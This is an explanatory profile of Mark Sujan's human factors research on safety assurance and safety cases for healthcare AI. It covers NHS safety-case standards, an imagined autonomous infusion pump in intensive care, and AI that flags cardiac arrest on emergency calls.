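# Mark Sujan on safety assurance and safety cases for AI systems

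## Who Mark Sujan is and what he argues about AI safety

Mark Sujan is a human factors specialist and Professor of Safety Science at the University of York. He studies how to show that AI is safe to use, mostly in healthcare, and he nearly always writes with co-authors. Throughout this work, he argues that a hospital can't learn enough about whether patients will be safe by testing an AI tool in isolation. The hospital also has to look at the staff who will use the tool, the work they already do and where they do it.

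### Career and posts

Sujan, who is not a clinician, told the charity Patient Safety Learning in an interview that he started in railway safety and moved on to aviation and petrochemicals, where employers already took human factors seriously. He came to patient safety "through pure coincidence", when the new National Patient Safety Agency asked him for a project on patient identification. Warwick Medical School later hired him as a lecturer, and he stayed about 15 years. Some people there thought his work was not science. He says he also learned from the rigour of medical research, and that he now often asks safety scientists in other industries whether they have solid evidence for their claims.

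In 2024 he took up a chair at York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy, which works on the safety of AI and autonomous systems. He said in the Centre's *Spotlight profile* (2024) that he wants new methods because railways, petrochemical plants and air traffic control have become too complex for the traditional ones. He still held the chair in August 2026, when the Centre's *Our team* page also listed him as a trustee of the Chartered Institute of Ergonomics and Human Factors (CIEHF), the UK professional body, and as chair of its group on AI and digital health.

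He also works for the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which investigates patient safety concerns across the NHS in England. As Senior Investigation Science Educator, he trains investigators and NHS staff, according to HSSIB's staff page *Mark Sujan*, last updated in December 2025. The government had planned to abolish HSSIB and give its work to the Care Quality Commission, the health and care regulator. Ministers dropped that plan in October 2026, as Patient Safety Learning reported in *Proposals to transfer the Health Services Safety Investigations Body functions* (2026).

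### Human factors, safety cases and where they came from

Human factors, also called ergonomics, is the study of how people work with tools, each other and organisations, and the design of systems to fit the way they work. Its practitioners observe how people actually work ("work-as-done"), because this often differs from what procedures describe and designers assume ("work-as-imagined"). They treat the people, technology, tasks and organisation as one sociotechnical system.

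This is why Sujan objects when someone blames an accident on "the human factor". The phrase uses the name of a discipline as a polite term for human error, and it focuses the investigation on one person. If a nurse sets a pump wrongly at the end of a long shift, a human factors specialist looks at the pump's display, the staffing and the interruptions. Telling the nurse to be more careful changes none of these, so the next nurse would face the same conditions.

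Safety assurance means providing justified confidence that a system is acceptably safe in its intended use. One way to do this is to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. The Health Foundation, a UK charity, describes the core of a typical safety case as showing that the organisation has identified all the risks, put suitable controls in place and set up monitoring to check that the controls keep working.

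The usual British test for "acceptably" is ALARP, short for "as low as reasonably practicable". An organisation must keep reducing a risk until the money, time or trouble required by the next measure would be grossly disproportionate to the safety gained. A hospital that could prevent many drug mix-ups with cheap coloured labels could not call its present risk ALARP.

Safety cases are used in goal-based regulation, where the regulator sets the goal and the operator chooses how to meet it, then has to argue that it has. A prescriptive regulator instead writes detailed rules and checks that companies follow them. Supporters of the goal-based approach say it keeps responsibility with the people who run the plant and leaves room for new designs. The drawback is that the regulator must be able to tell a good argument from a bad one.

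British industries mostly adopted safety cases after disasters. A 1957 fire in a plutonium-producing reactor at Windscale led to the country's first Nuclear Installations Act and a nuclear inspectorate, according to Nuclear Engineering International, and the nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965. Offshore oil followed after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in July 1988, killing 167 people. The first of the Cullen Inquiry's 106 recommendations, quoted in *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (Thompson and Taylor, 2018), was that operators should have to submit a safety case for each installation. After the King's Cross fire of 1987 and the Clapham derailment of 1988, regulations in 1994 required every railway operator to prepare a safety case.

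Healthcare adopted safety cases later than other industries, and less fully. Manufacturers of health IT for the NHS in England have had to submit clinical safety cases since 2013, but Sujan and his frequent co-author Ibrahim Habli, a York computer scientist, regard that regime as narrowly focused on technology and lacking organisational support (Sujan and Habli, 2023). In *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (2016), they and their colleagues looked for lessons from other industries. Even in those industries, people dispute whether safety cases improve safety.

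### Where AI meets clinical work

Sujan argues that AI safety depends on more than the quality of the data and the accuracy of the model. He accepts that both matter, and machine-learning engineers naturally concentrate on them, but he told the Centre for Assuring Autonomy that "safety issues typically arise at the point where AI is integrated into clinical systems".

Sujan's example is breast screening, where two people currently look at each mammogram. In future, one person with an AI tool might do it, which would help the NHS with its backlog, and Sujan counts that as a real benefit. The problem is assuming that the AI simply replaces the second reader. A reader who sees the AI's marks on the image may not form an independent opinion, as two human readers can. If that reader comes to rely on the marks, the screening programme has lost a check that the people running it think is still in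 place. Even a high accuracy figure for the AI would not reveal the loss. Sujan wants designers to ask whether the reader can easily spot a wrong output, how the tool affects the flow of work and how it changes relations between people.

Sujan calls the assumption that a machine can just replace a person at a task the substitution "myth". One of his examples comes from the ambulance service. When researchers ran AI tools on data from past emergency calls, the tools recognised cardiac arrest faster and more reliably than human call handlers. Researchers then tried AI on live calls in one call centre, and it did not improve outcomes. Sujan asked call handlers why these calls are hard. They mentioned bad phone reception, slurred speech and callers who could not accept how serious the situation was. An AI that cleaned up the sound might therefore help more than one that competes with the call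 handler to make the diagnosis.

*Human Factors and Ergonomics in Healthcare AI*, a CIEHF white paper whose development Sujan led, describes two more cases. In a retrospective test, a Google Health system detected diabetic eye disease about as accurately as specialists did. When clinics in Thailand adopted it, the system rejected many photographs as too poor to grade, including some that human readers could have used. Staff repeatedly retook pictures, patients waited longer or went for unnecessary referrals, and a slow internet connection could delay a whole clinic. The other case is a widely used model for predicting sepsis, which was much less accurate in an independent evaluation than in its developers' own and produced many false alerts.

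The Thai clinics support Sujan's claim well. The ambulance trial is weaker support, since a null result in one call centre does not show where the problem was. The sepsis case fits least well, because better technical testing could catch a model's loss of accuracy on new patients without any study of how nurses work. "Typically" is also a claim about frequency, and none of these studies measured how often AI safety problems begin with integration and how often with the model. They show that good test results can mislead, which is less than Sujan claims but enough to make a laboratory score poor grounds for putting a tool on a ward.

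### Eight principles for healthcare AI

The white paper grew out of a York-funded project and had more than 30 contributors from several disciplines. Sujan dated it to 2020 when he spoke to the Centre in 2024, but the University of York project page gives September 2021. The later date must be right, since the text mentions a training programme that CIEHF launched in July 2021. Sujan may have said 2020 because CIEHF set up its digital health and AI group that year.

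The white paper contains eight principles, which Sujan, Pool and Salmon (2022) condensed for a medical informatics journal in *Eight human factors and ergonomics principles for healthcare artificial intelligence*. All but the last of the clinical examples below come from these two documents.

1. AI should support situation awareness, a person's running grasp of what is going on and what will happen next. An anaesthetist has to notice a change in heart rate, work out what it means and predict how the patient will respond to a drug. One who sees only the AI's recommendation can lose touch with the readings behind it.
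2. Someone should assess the effect on workload, because AI can add work as well as remove it. Intensive care staff may already face over 1,000 alarms in a shift, and people who hear that many start to answer them late or not at all.
3. Designers and hospitals need a strategy against automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output even when it is wrong. A radiologist may stop looking hard at scans that the AI has called clear.
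4. AI should explain its behaviour and let users query it, so that they have grounds for trust. A doctor might want to know what the AI would conclude if one test result changed, and a patient may need a different kind of explanation altogether.
5. Human–AI teaming requires the AI to behave like a good colleague, above all at handover. Clinicians can already pass on an injured patient in a set order (age, time, mechanism, injuries, signs, treatments), and Sujan and his co-authors want something comparable for an AI that has to give a task back to a person.
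6. Training should keep people's own skills alive and teach them roughly how the AI works, in protected time during working hours. When a second nurse double-checks an infusion, the check often serves as a lesson too, and an autonomous pump would do away with it.
7. Relationships between people can suffer. In one US emergency department, data entry took up about 40% of physicians' time and direct care of patients less than 30%, and that was before anyone added AI.
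8. Ethical issues include fairness, privacy and respect for autonomy. A skin cancer tool whose developers trained it mostly on pale skin, for instance, might miss cancers on dark skin.

Sujan and colleagues acknowledge that much of this is old. In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation", in which designers automate what they can, leave people the tasks that are too hard to automate, and take away the practice that would have prepared them for those tasks. Machine learning adds models that even experts struggle to explain, and systems active enough to seem more like a new team member than a new tool.

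The list gives a hospital little help in deciding whether a particular product is safe. CIEHF does describe ways of measuring some of these effects, such as freezing a simulation partway through and quizzing the clinician on what is happening. But the principles include no pass mark, so a hospital could not use them to decide whether to keep using an AI that made its nurses 10% busier. CIEHF is also tentative about how to remedy automation bias, saying only that interactive explanation could "potentially" reduce over-reliance. It meant to start a conversation, though, and says outright that it was not writing a how-to guide.

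The principles reached people who write standards. BS 30440 is the British Standards Institution's framework for validating AI in healthcare, and Haider Husain, who chaired the panel behind it, credits the York programme with getting human factors clauses into it. In the University of York's *Safer AI in healthcare*, Husain names usability, consistency, training, explanation, control, automation bias and over-reliance. York published his statement to promote the project's influence, but he was in a position to know. His list leaves out workload, situation awareness and relationships with patients, the effects that a developer would find hardest to test without going into a hospital.

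In 2024 Sujan named two problems he considered immediate, separate from his longer-term worries about societal and existential risk. The first is that the rules change so fast, and regulators and standards bodies publish so many documents, that people lose track of what applies to them. BS 30440 has merits, but it adds to the number of documents. The second is that many organisations are keen to adopt AI but do not know what policies they need to assure its safety once it is running. Few of them have anyone to ask, and in an interview with Patient Safety Learning at least a year earlier, Sujan said that the whole NHS employed five human factors specialists.

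## Safety cases written by hospital teams

### The question in 2016

In their 2016 review, Sujan and colleagues asked whether healthcare providers should write safety cases, as nuclear plants and railways do. They had done the groundwork in early 2011, when specialists wrote a rapid literature review for each of six UK industries: cars, civil aviation, defence, nuclear power, petrochemicals and railways. Two other experts checked each review, and people from industry and healthcare discussed the findings at a workshop. The team acknowledged that rapid reviews could miss material or introduce bias.

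They thought a hospital could usefully write a safety case to set out the risks its patients face. But they doubted that it made sense, at least in the short term, to ask the hospital to prove to a regulator that its services were acceptably safe.

One reason was that the NHS had no agreed definition of "acceptably safe". The six industries all use the ALARP test. Hospitals had to keep a register of known risks, but they did not normally have to show that they had reduced those risks far enough. Improvement teams decided for themselves which risks to tackle and when to stop. Sujan and colleagues conceded that ALARP might be too strict for a health service with a tight budget and an ageing population.

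Trust was another difficulty, because a hospital that records its risks frankly also gives its regulator reasons to intervene. The authors wanted regulators to assure hospitals that they would not suffer for being frank.

Other industries had also found problems with safety cases. Petrochemical safety reports often run to several hundred pages, and when an operator pays consultants for a standard one, the people who run the plant learn little from it. The Health Foundation, which funded the work, listed safety cases "being produced by the wrong people" among the risks.

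Sujan had earlier hoped that safety cases would achieve more. While the Health Foundation was testing them in hospitals, HSJ, a trade journal for NHS managers, quoted him as saying that they could "radically change" how assessors judge whether an organisation is safe. Assessors might look at how well the organisation prevents incidents instead of checking compliance.

### Thirteen safety cases

The test was Safer Clinical Systems, a programme that the Health Foundation funded and a team at Warwick University developed. Eight NHS hospital sites took part between 2011 and 2014. Five of them continued until 2016, along with one new site. Each site formed a clinical team and chose a pathway, the route that patients with a particular need take through care. One team chose medication for people with Parkinson's disease as they move between their GP and the hospital. Another chose the handover from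 daytime staff to the out-of-hours team.

The teams had to look for hazards before anyone came to harm, introduce controls and write up this work as a safety case. The safety case was supposed to include a safety claim stating how safe the pathway now was, and a "confidence argument" explaining how the team had reduced the risks to as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Its main readers would be the hospital's own executives and board.

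In *What can Safety Cases offer for patient safety?*, Liberati, Martin and colleagues (2023) evaluated the programme. They conducted 143 interviews at the nine sites and with the programme's leaders, and read the 13 safety cases the teams submitted. A fourteenth was never submitted because one site struggled to carry out the programme.

The teams were good at finding hazards. Eleven of the safety cases gave the number found, which ranged from 5 to 99 with a median of 22. The team that found 99 reported that its pathway was still less reliable than it should be and needed a radical redesign. Many teams found it hard to draw the boundary of their pathway, so the counts probably reflect where they drew it as well as how dangerous the care was. One participant, after years in the same hospital, called it "quite an eye-opener" to learn what colleagues actually did.

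The teams were much worse at arguing that their pathways were safe. None of the 13 safety cases made an unambiguous safety claim with a strong argument behind it, and no site explicitly discussed whether it had reduced risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Some teams listed their project's activities instead of making a claim. Others compared the risk from each hazard before and after their changes, without judging the pathway as a whole. Inexperience explains part of this. These clinicians were learning the techniques as they went, whereas in other industries trained safety engineers design the risk controls.

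Better training would not have solved the rest of the problem. A team that finds a serious hazard it cannot remove cannot truthfully claim that the pathway is safe, so some teams may have been right to leave that claim out. The hazards they could not remove included short staffing, incompatible IT systems and delays in discharging patients. Some teams described such problems hoping the board would act, and one told its board outright that its processes were unsafe. But the boards could not solve these problems alone either, because the solutions needed money and cooperation from across the health system.

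Executives also had to weigh hazards that a team had predicted against those that had already hurt someone. One compared this to councils that wait for a death before they pay for a pedestrian crossing. Another feared that a safety case would draw money to one well-documented pathway while care elsewhere was "actually terrible". A hospital has hundreds of pathways, and nobody would read a safety case for each. Some executives could not see what a safety case added to the risk register they already had.

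No regulator took part, so executives may have felt little pressure to act on what they read, and Liberati and colleagues draw no conclusion about what a compulsory scheme would achieve. They also could not assess whether patients became safer, partly because of problems with the data on care and its outcomes. They showed that hospital teams can use the method to find hazards, which is a useful result, but a hospital would need to know more before paying for hundreds of safety cases.

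Sujan and Habli responded with an editorial in the same journal, *Changing the patient safety mindset* (2024). According to a summary by Patient Safety Learning, they argue that both the programme and patient safety work more widely would benefit from safety cases. They disclosed that they had both been part of the Safer Clinical Systems team. The evaluators declared no competing interests, although the Health Foundation paid for both their study and the programme.

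### Improvement first, legal duty later

Sujan and Habli had already taken a cautious position on digital technology in *Safety cases for digital health innovations* (2021). In December 2020 the Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch (HSIB), the predecessor of HSSIB, had suggested that hospitals use safety cases for smart infusion pumps. Sujan and Habli agreed that safety cases could help. They thought that hospitals should use them to improve services, at least in the short term, and that a legal duty was not the best place to start. They warned that if the NHS took up the idea without preparation, people might misunderstand it and care would be no safer.

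An infusion pump delivers a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate. A smart pump also checks the setting against a drug library, which lists drugs and their dose limits, and warns staff when a dose is outside those limits. Staff still choose the dose. Sujan and Habli use the smart pump to show what a hospital would do at each of five stages.

The hospital first defines the scope by describing everything it is about to introduce, including the drug library that its own staff compile and the connections to other IT systems. It also works out who will use the pumps (doctors as well as nurses) and how people work on its wards. The organisations that HSIB investigated seem not to have understood these things. Next, the hospital looks for hazards across the whole system. A pump can work perfectly and still contribute to an overdose if the drug libraries are not standardised and a doctor gets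 confused about a drug's concentration.

For each hazard, the hospital then records either a control or its reason for not having one. If it keeps a non-standard library, it has to record its reason and how it will manage the risk. Once the pumps are in use, staff audit the event logs. If nurses override the warnings more often than the hospital expected, one of its assumptions was wrong. In the final stage, modification, the hospital plans how to update the libraries promptly over its network and considers what could happen if it does not, since a pump with an old library would check prescriptions against out-of-date limits.

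A hospital could learn something from this even if no regulator read the result. But Sujan and Habli constructed the example from HSIB's findings, so they had the benefit of hindsight. A team without such findings may not think of the drug library.

They doubt that most health systems are ready for compulsory safety cases because of five conditions for success, which they take from a 2012 report by the Australian researcher Andrew Hopkins:

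- Operators already have an established framework for managing risks or hazards.
- The law requires them to make their case to the regulator.
- The regulator is competent and independent.
- The workforce is involved.
- The operator has a general duty of care.

Most health systems do not meet these conditions, according to Sujan and Habli. Much patient safety work starts from harm that has already happened, and regulators give hospitals no incentive to reduce risk itself. Regulators also lack practice with safety cases. Sujan and colleagues reported in 2016 that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked for them only for infusion pumps, because it did not yet have the skills to ask for them more widely.

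This is a problem for their own proposal, because two of Hopkins's conditions concern the law and the regulator, and neither is met when a hospital writes safety cases voluntarily. The closest precedent is the car industry, where companies write safety cases under an international standard that regulators do not mandate. In 2016 Sujan and colleagues found no published evidence of what those safety cases were worth, and no agreement about it within the industry.

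### Do safety cases make anything safer?

Critics object more generally that nobody has shown that safety cases improve safety anywhere. The American safety engineer Nancy Leveson made this objection in 2011, and also argued that regulators would struggle to become good at judging safety cases because each one has its own kind of argument and evidence.

Sujan and colleagues largely concede the point about evidence, and add evidence against their own position. Certifying an aircraft does not require a safety case, yet aviation has extremely low accident rates. An evaluation of Britain's rules on major chemical hazards, which do require one, found no direct evidence that the rules had reduced the risk of accidents. In support of safety cases, they cite a study of oil and gas in Australia and New Zealand, which found that the industry still accepted them as the most effective approach despite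 poor implementation. Industry opinion is weaker evidence than a fall in accidents would be.

Critics often point to the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the independent review, criticised how the organisations involved wrote and assessed safety cases, and questioned whether they fully understood ALARP. He found poor risk management across the organisations that designed, operated and assessed the aircraft, and a culture in which people had come to treat safety as a matter of ticking boxes.

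The loss of the Nimrod showed that an organisation can have a safety case without managing its risks. It is weaker evidence that safety cases do no good, because we can't know from one accident how many others they may have prevented. The loss should still worry hospitals. British defence had required safety cases for about ten years by then, and if experienced engineers could fall into box-ticking, an overstretched ward team with a deadline could do so more easily.

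Sujan and Habli accept that conclusive evidence is lacking, and give two reasons. Industries mostly use safety cases to prevent catastrophes, such as the loss of an aircraft, that are too rare for meaningful statistics. Safety cases also vary a great deal, and people who promote them often don't specify which benefits they expect or how these would come about, so researchers have no clear claim to test.

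The first reason is more convincing for the nuclear industry than for medicine. Patients are harmed often enough for statistical analysis, as Sujan and Habli themselves point out, and health researchers are used to evaluating complicated changes. Yet nobody has made much use of these advantages. The FDA received over 56,000 reports of adverse events with infusion pumps between 2005 and 2009 and then recommended safety cases for the pumps. By 2021, nobody had evaluated how these safety cases affected adverse events. Safer Clinical Systems ran for about five years and did not settle the question either.

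Their second reason is close to an admission because it applies to their own side of the debate. They want researchers to explain how a safety case would lead to better outcomes and then test that explanation. Until someone does, hospitals have only the plausible argument that other people can check reasoning more easily once it is written down.

### The two NHS standards

In England, two standards already call for safety cases for health IT. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers and DCB0160 to the hospitals and other organisations that use their products. Both require a clinical risk management process in which a clinical safety officer, a clinician trained in digital safety, carries out the assessments. A manufacturer can reuse one safety case for every customer, but each hospital must assess the product again in its own setting. In doing so, a hospital could catch the integration problems that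 concern Sujan most.

Most hospitals have no record of writing safety cases for most of their digital products. *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards* (Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues, 2025) reports on freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations, which disclosed 14,747 deployments of digital technology. Among the deployments for which organisations gave details of assurance, 17.3% had both safety cases, the manufacturer's and the hospital's, and 70.1% had neither on record. Without these documents, a hospital cannot show that anyone looked for hazards, though their absence does not make a product dangerous.

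The same researchers later found that each organisation had on average about one full-time clinical safety officer, according to BMJ Group's *Due to lack of safety architecture to support envisaged digital transformation*, published in August 2026. That probably overstates the time available, since most officers also have other jobs. Sujan and Habli had warned that safety cases depend on trained people, and these figures support that warning. If most products lack safety cases even when national standards call for them, few hospitals seem likely to write them voluntarily.

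NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that health and care bodies must "have regard to" the standards, which is a weaker duty than having to comply. However, its *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* tells developers that they are legally required to meet them. Changes to the law that took effect in July 2025 and February 2026 allow for a full duty to comply, including for IT suppliers. NHS England will probably use these powers when it revises the standards.

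That revision is under way. In 2025 NHS England held 11 focus groups, all of which wanted the requirements to stay mandatory and named AI governance among the gaps. A public consultation ran from 29 June to 11 September 2026, according to NHS England's *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. The only question devoted to AI was whether the implementation guidance should cover it, and it was in an optional part of the survey. NHS England told respondents that changes to the standards themselves would probably come from answers to a different part, where they could propose new requirements for AI in an open text box. If few did, hospitals may get more guidance on AI without any new duty to follow it.

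## An AI-controlled infusion pump in intensive care

The smart pumps that Sujan and Habli wrote about in 2021 leave the choice of dose to staff. In an earlier project, Sujan asked what a hospital would need to know before letting a pump choose the dose itself. The University of York's *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Intravenous Medication Management Systems (SAM)* describes this project, which he led at one intensive care unit in Derby. The unit had no AI pump, so the SAM team imagined one and studied the work it would become part of.

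### The imagined pump

The team came from Human Reliability Associates (a safety consultancy), NHS Digital (then responsible for NHS IT in England) and the Royal Derby Hospital. They wanted to know whether such a pump could reduce medication errors. Sujan, Furniss and colleagues (2020), in *Human Factors of Using Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, cite an estimate that 237 million of these errors happen in England each year and cause over 700 deaths. Errors are especially likely when staff give drugs into a vein.

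The unit treated about 1,300 patients a year, usually with one nurse for each patient. Doctors wrote prescriptions on paper and nurses used conventional smart pumps. For the study, the team invented a 68-year-old patient with type 2 diabetes, pneumonia and sepsis who needs insulin, and described the patient's care at three levels:

- **Manual:** A nurse checks about 70 pieces of information by hand, programs the pump and starts it. The nurse then reviews the patient's blood sugar regularly and adjusts the rate according to a protocol.
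- **Automated:** The pump checks the patient, nurse, prescription and syringe by barcode, then programs itself without a final human confirmation. It calls the nurse only if something on record, such as a steroid prescription, could make the usual protocol ineffective.
- **Autonomous:** The pump also chooses the protocol and measures blood sugar continuously. Within set limits, it learns how much insulin this patient needs and changes the rate before the blood sugar goes too high or too low.

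### What people expected of it

*Stakeholder perceptions of the safety and assurance of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Sujan, White and colleagues, 2022) reports 26 interviews from 2019 about this scenario. The interviewees were four former intensive care patients, 13 hospital staff, five technology developers and four people who worked in regulation or standards. The staff included nurses, pharmacists, educators and managers, but only one trainee anaesthetist. The findings fall into five groups, which largely follow the interview questions.

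The first group concerns benefits, drawbacks and the patient's experience. Some participants in every group thought AI could reduce errors, for instance in calculating doses when staff are tired. Several expected it to save staff time for other care, but an intensive care nurse said it would "probably only free up seconds", because she already checks the pumps while assessing the patient. All four patients valued the company of nurses. Sujan similarly says in the University of York's *A systems perspective of AI in healthcare* that a nurse who comes to check a pump also finds out how the patient is feeling. If the hospital counts the visit only as pump work, it may send the nurse elsewhere once the pump can run on its own.

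Clinicians wanted to keep their skills, understand what the pump was doing and be able to override it. Nurses who spend a whole shift with one patient feel responsible for that patient's treatment. Some staff had seen colleagues lose skills after earlier systems came in, and one educator feared that people would glance at an automated pump and assume all was well.

The third group of findings is about safety assurance. Participants thought that the existing methods for medical devices, such as independent review and a written safety argument, were a good start, but they saw two gaps. A pump that keeps learning may change after someone has assessed it, and its training data may not cover enough kinds of patient. An educator explained that steroids, adrenaline, feeding and even the fluid in which staff dissolve another drug can all change a patient's blood sugar. One regulator suggested adding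 simulated data to cover rare combinations.

On regulation, one participant guessed that existing practice would cover about 80% of what AI needs. An AI developer said that regulators should treat AI like any other device, while a medical device developer wanted a "cultural change among regulators", who were used to certifying products that stay the same. The regulators accepted that they would have to assess changes repeatedly, but wanted developers to prove their competence first. A possible compromise was to agree in advance how far the AI could change before it needed a new approval.

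The last group covers how incidents would be investigated, which worried the staff. Several participants liked that the pump would log everything it did, because investigators would depend less on memory. Others asked how investigators would use the log. One nurse imagined a patient dying because a pump had stopped giving noradrenaline, a drug that keeps blood pressure up, and having to answer for it at an inquest: "Is it good enough to say well the pump didn't tell me?" A developer also expected clinicians to be held responsible unless they could prove otherwise. Manufacturers might delay an investigation to protect their reputation or their valuable training data.

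A log could clear a nurse by showing that the pump never raised an alarm, but it could also show that the alarm sounded for ten minutes while the nurse was helping someone else. The interviews do not establish whom a court would blame, but a nurse who fears being blamed may refuse to rely on the pump even when it is right, which could affect safety.

The interviewees were all from one country, spoke before the pandemic, and were giving opinions about a machine that nobody had used. The interviews show which concerns exist, but Sujan and colleagues rarely say how many people held a view, so readers can't tell how common each concern is. The nurse's remark about saving seconds is stronger evidence than most, because she was describing work she already did.

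### Three methods for finding hazards

The team also analysed the pump with three methods and compared them in the University of York's *Identifying hazardous system behaviour*. Each method draws attention to a different kind of problem.

The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) describes how work varies from day to day. Analysts divide the work into functions, such as ordering a drug or connecting a line, and ask how variation in one function affects the others. In *Using FRAM to explore sources of performance variability in intravenous infusion administration* (2020), Furniss, Nelson and colleagues identified 38 functions in the Derby unit's infusion work. They built their FRAM model in roughly monthly meetings over about nine months, with clinicians from the unit on the team.

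Under official guidance, a written prescription should be complete, but in practice it rarely is. In an emergency, a doctor may give a spoken order and write it down later. When an infusion is about to run out and the doctor is away, a nurse may continue it, expecting the doctor to renew the order. If a detail is missing, the nurse considers how potent and urgent the drug is and how hard it would be to find the doctor. Double-checking varies for similar reasons. A second nurse is supposed to check each infusion, but nurses are also supposed to stay with their own patients.

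A designer who knew only the official procedure might build a pump that won't start without a written prescription. Furniss and colleagues warn that this could be "disastrous in urgent cases". They chose not to judge whether each variation was good or bad, and they left ordinary errors out of the analysis. They therefore explain why a nurse might start a drug early, but they do not show how often this harms a patient.

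SHERPA, the Systematic Human Error Reduction and Prediction Approach, covers those errors. Analysts break a task into steps and ask what a person could get wrong at each one. One standard type of error is the right action on the wrong object, such as printing the correct label and sticking it on the wrong syringe. The analysts then look for conditions that make the error more likely and try to remove them through design. These conditions might include interruptions or two similar syringes lying side by side.

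Automation would not necessarily prevent this error. If the pump identified the drug from a barcode on the misplaced label, every check could pass and the pump would deliver the wrong drug. The Derby unit had reduced the risk by buying insulin and several other high-risk drugs ready to give. A unit whose nurses mix more of their own infusions would have more opportunities for the error. SHERPA is less suited to analysing technical failures, such as a network fault that cuts the pump off from the hospital's records.

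Bow-tie analysis can deal with technical failures more directly. Analysts put a hazard in the middle of a diagram, with the barriers that should prevent it on the left and those that should limit the harm on the right. They also ask what could weaken each barrier. The team used SMART, an NHS Digital toolset built around this method. Their example is a pump that operates as if it were authorised to go outside clinical guidelines when it is not.

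A barrier on the left might be a check that a named doctor has given permission. A barrier on the right might be an alarm and a nurse who can stop the infusion. A hard limit on the infusion rate would count as a separate barrier only if someone set or checked it independently. In the team's scenario, the pump selects its own limits and no person confirms them, so one software fault could both make the pump depart from the guidelines and remove the limit meant to contain the damage.

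The methods can also favour conflicting design choices. FRAM gives a reason to let nurses override the prescription check, but in a bow-tie diagram the same override is a way around a barrier. Sujan and colleagues propose that the pump should allow the override and then remind the doctor to complete the order. Nurses would keep the flexibility they need in an emergency, but somebody would still have to monitor how often they used the override.

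The team bases its case for using several methods on examples like these, which show that a single method can miss something important. They do not claim to have shown that three methods find more hazards than one. They think a clean comparison is impossible, because analysts differ from each other and learn about the work as they go.

### Handing control back to a person

An autonomous pump will sometimes be unable to manage a patient and will then have to return control to a person. Sujan and colleagues divide this handover into four design questions: when the pump should hand over, to whom, what information it should give and how.

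It is difficult to judge when the pump should hand over to staff. One educator described a patient on the highest planned dose of insulin whose blood sugar is still 25, several times the normal level, after 15 minutes. The pump could go on raising the dose or call for help. Waiting until it has clearly failed would leave the nurse with a patient who is already in trouble, but calling at every doubt would add to the alarms that intensive care staff already struggle to answer. The authors favour a gradual handover, in which the pump predicts that it will lose control and warns people early enough for them to prepare.

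In the authors' example, the pump sounds an alarm and puts an alert on the patient's electronic record. The nurse at the bedside is the obvious person to call, but a doctor elsewhere may have to decide what to do next, and the authors consider a text message for this case. Whoever takes over needs more information than an alarm provides, so the nurse can see why the pump raised the alert, how much insulin it has given and what it predicts will happen.

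These four questions leave out what the pump should do if nobody answers. In the scenario it can change the rate within its limits or stop the infusion, and neither is always safe. Too much insulin can cause dangerously low blood sugar, so continuing to raise the dose could be the worst choice. Stopping insulin lets blood sugar rise, usually slowly enough for someone to act. If the same pump were giving noradrenaline, stopping could make the patient's blood pressure collapse within minutes. A designer would need different fallbacks for different drugs and a second person for the pump to call, and would have to justify each of these choices in the safety case.

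Even a nurse who answers at once may not be ready to take over. The authors cite research finding that drivers can need up to eight seconds to regain full control of a self-driving car. A nurse managing insulin usually has more time than a driver on a motorway, but also has more to work out.

Supervision between handovers raises a similar problem. In one example, the pump fails to detect that a patient with sepsis needs tighter control of blood sugar, and a nurse notices because she was trained on the pump's weaknesses. That may be optimistic, since the same paper cites a study in which drivers learned about the limits of an automated car but still came to rely on it within a week, spending most of the journey reading or on their phones. The authors acknowledge that the evidence for remedies against automation bias is "far from clear". They suggest that hospitals might need a new specialist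 role, an AI nurse, to supervise such systems.

SAM produced a list of things a developer should design for and a hospital should check. It could not show that a pump with these features would be safer, because there was no pump and the team measured no patient outcomes. The list also comes from one unit with plenty of nurses. On an ordinary ward, where one nurse may look after seven to twelve patients, an unanswered alarm would be a bigger problem.

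### AI on emergency calls

Sujan's other main example, the AI that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest, was a real system. Its live trial took place in Copenhagen, and the figures help to explain the disappointing result. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, randomly assigned whether dispatchers saw an alert on calls that the AI had flagged. Among the 654 confirmed cardiac arrests they analysed, dispatchers recognised 93.1% with the alert and 90.5% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

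If dispatchers had followed every alert they saw, they would have recognised 22 more cardiac arrests. But about 82% of the alerts were false, so a dispatcher who doubted one was usually right. The trial could also have missed a modest benefit, because the researchers designed it to detect a difference of ten percentage points, even though dispatchers without the alert missed only 9.5% of these cases.

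In *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response*, Sujan, Thimbleby and colleagues (2022) also suggest that false alarms may have reduced users' confidence in the AI, or that the Danish dispatchers were already too good to improve much. Their own project, ASSIST, prepared for the Welsh Ambulance Service's possible use of a system made by the company Corti and used in the same Danish pilot. They planned to interview 15 to 20 staff and write a safety case, testing the system only in simulation. Two of the six authors worked for Corti, which gave the team access to the developer but also gave those authors an interest in the result.

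In Wales, the system would have to understand Welsh as well as English, but few people report a cardiac arrest in Welsh, so there would be little data to train it on. The safety case would have to argue that the system could still handle calls in Welsh. According to the University of York's *ASsuring Safe artificial Intelligence in ambulance Service 999 Triaging (ASSIST)*, the team completed the interviews, used them to define safety requirements and began the safety case.

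### A review of 22 projects

The Assuring Autonomy International Programme, a partnership between York and the charity Lloyd's Register Foundation, supported 22 demonstrator projects, including SAM and ASSIST. Seven were in health and social care, and others dealt with cars, ships, drones and farm robots. In *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments*, Preston, Sujan and Habli (2025) reviewed all 22 to see where researchers had taken a human-centred approach. They used the term to mean studying how people, technology and organisations interact, which goes beyond building something people will find useful.

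The reviewers don't say how many projects met this standard, but they write that those taking a human-centred approach to safety were "in the minority" and name four that did so at least in part. Consulting stakeholders was more common. One car project called its framework human-centred because the framework predicted how drivers would take back control. The reviewers disagreed because the project as a whole did not examine the wider system.

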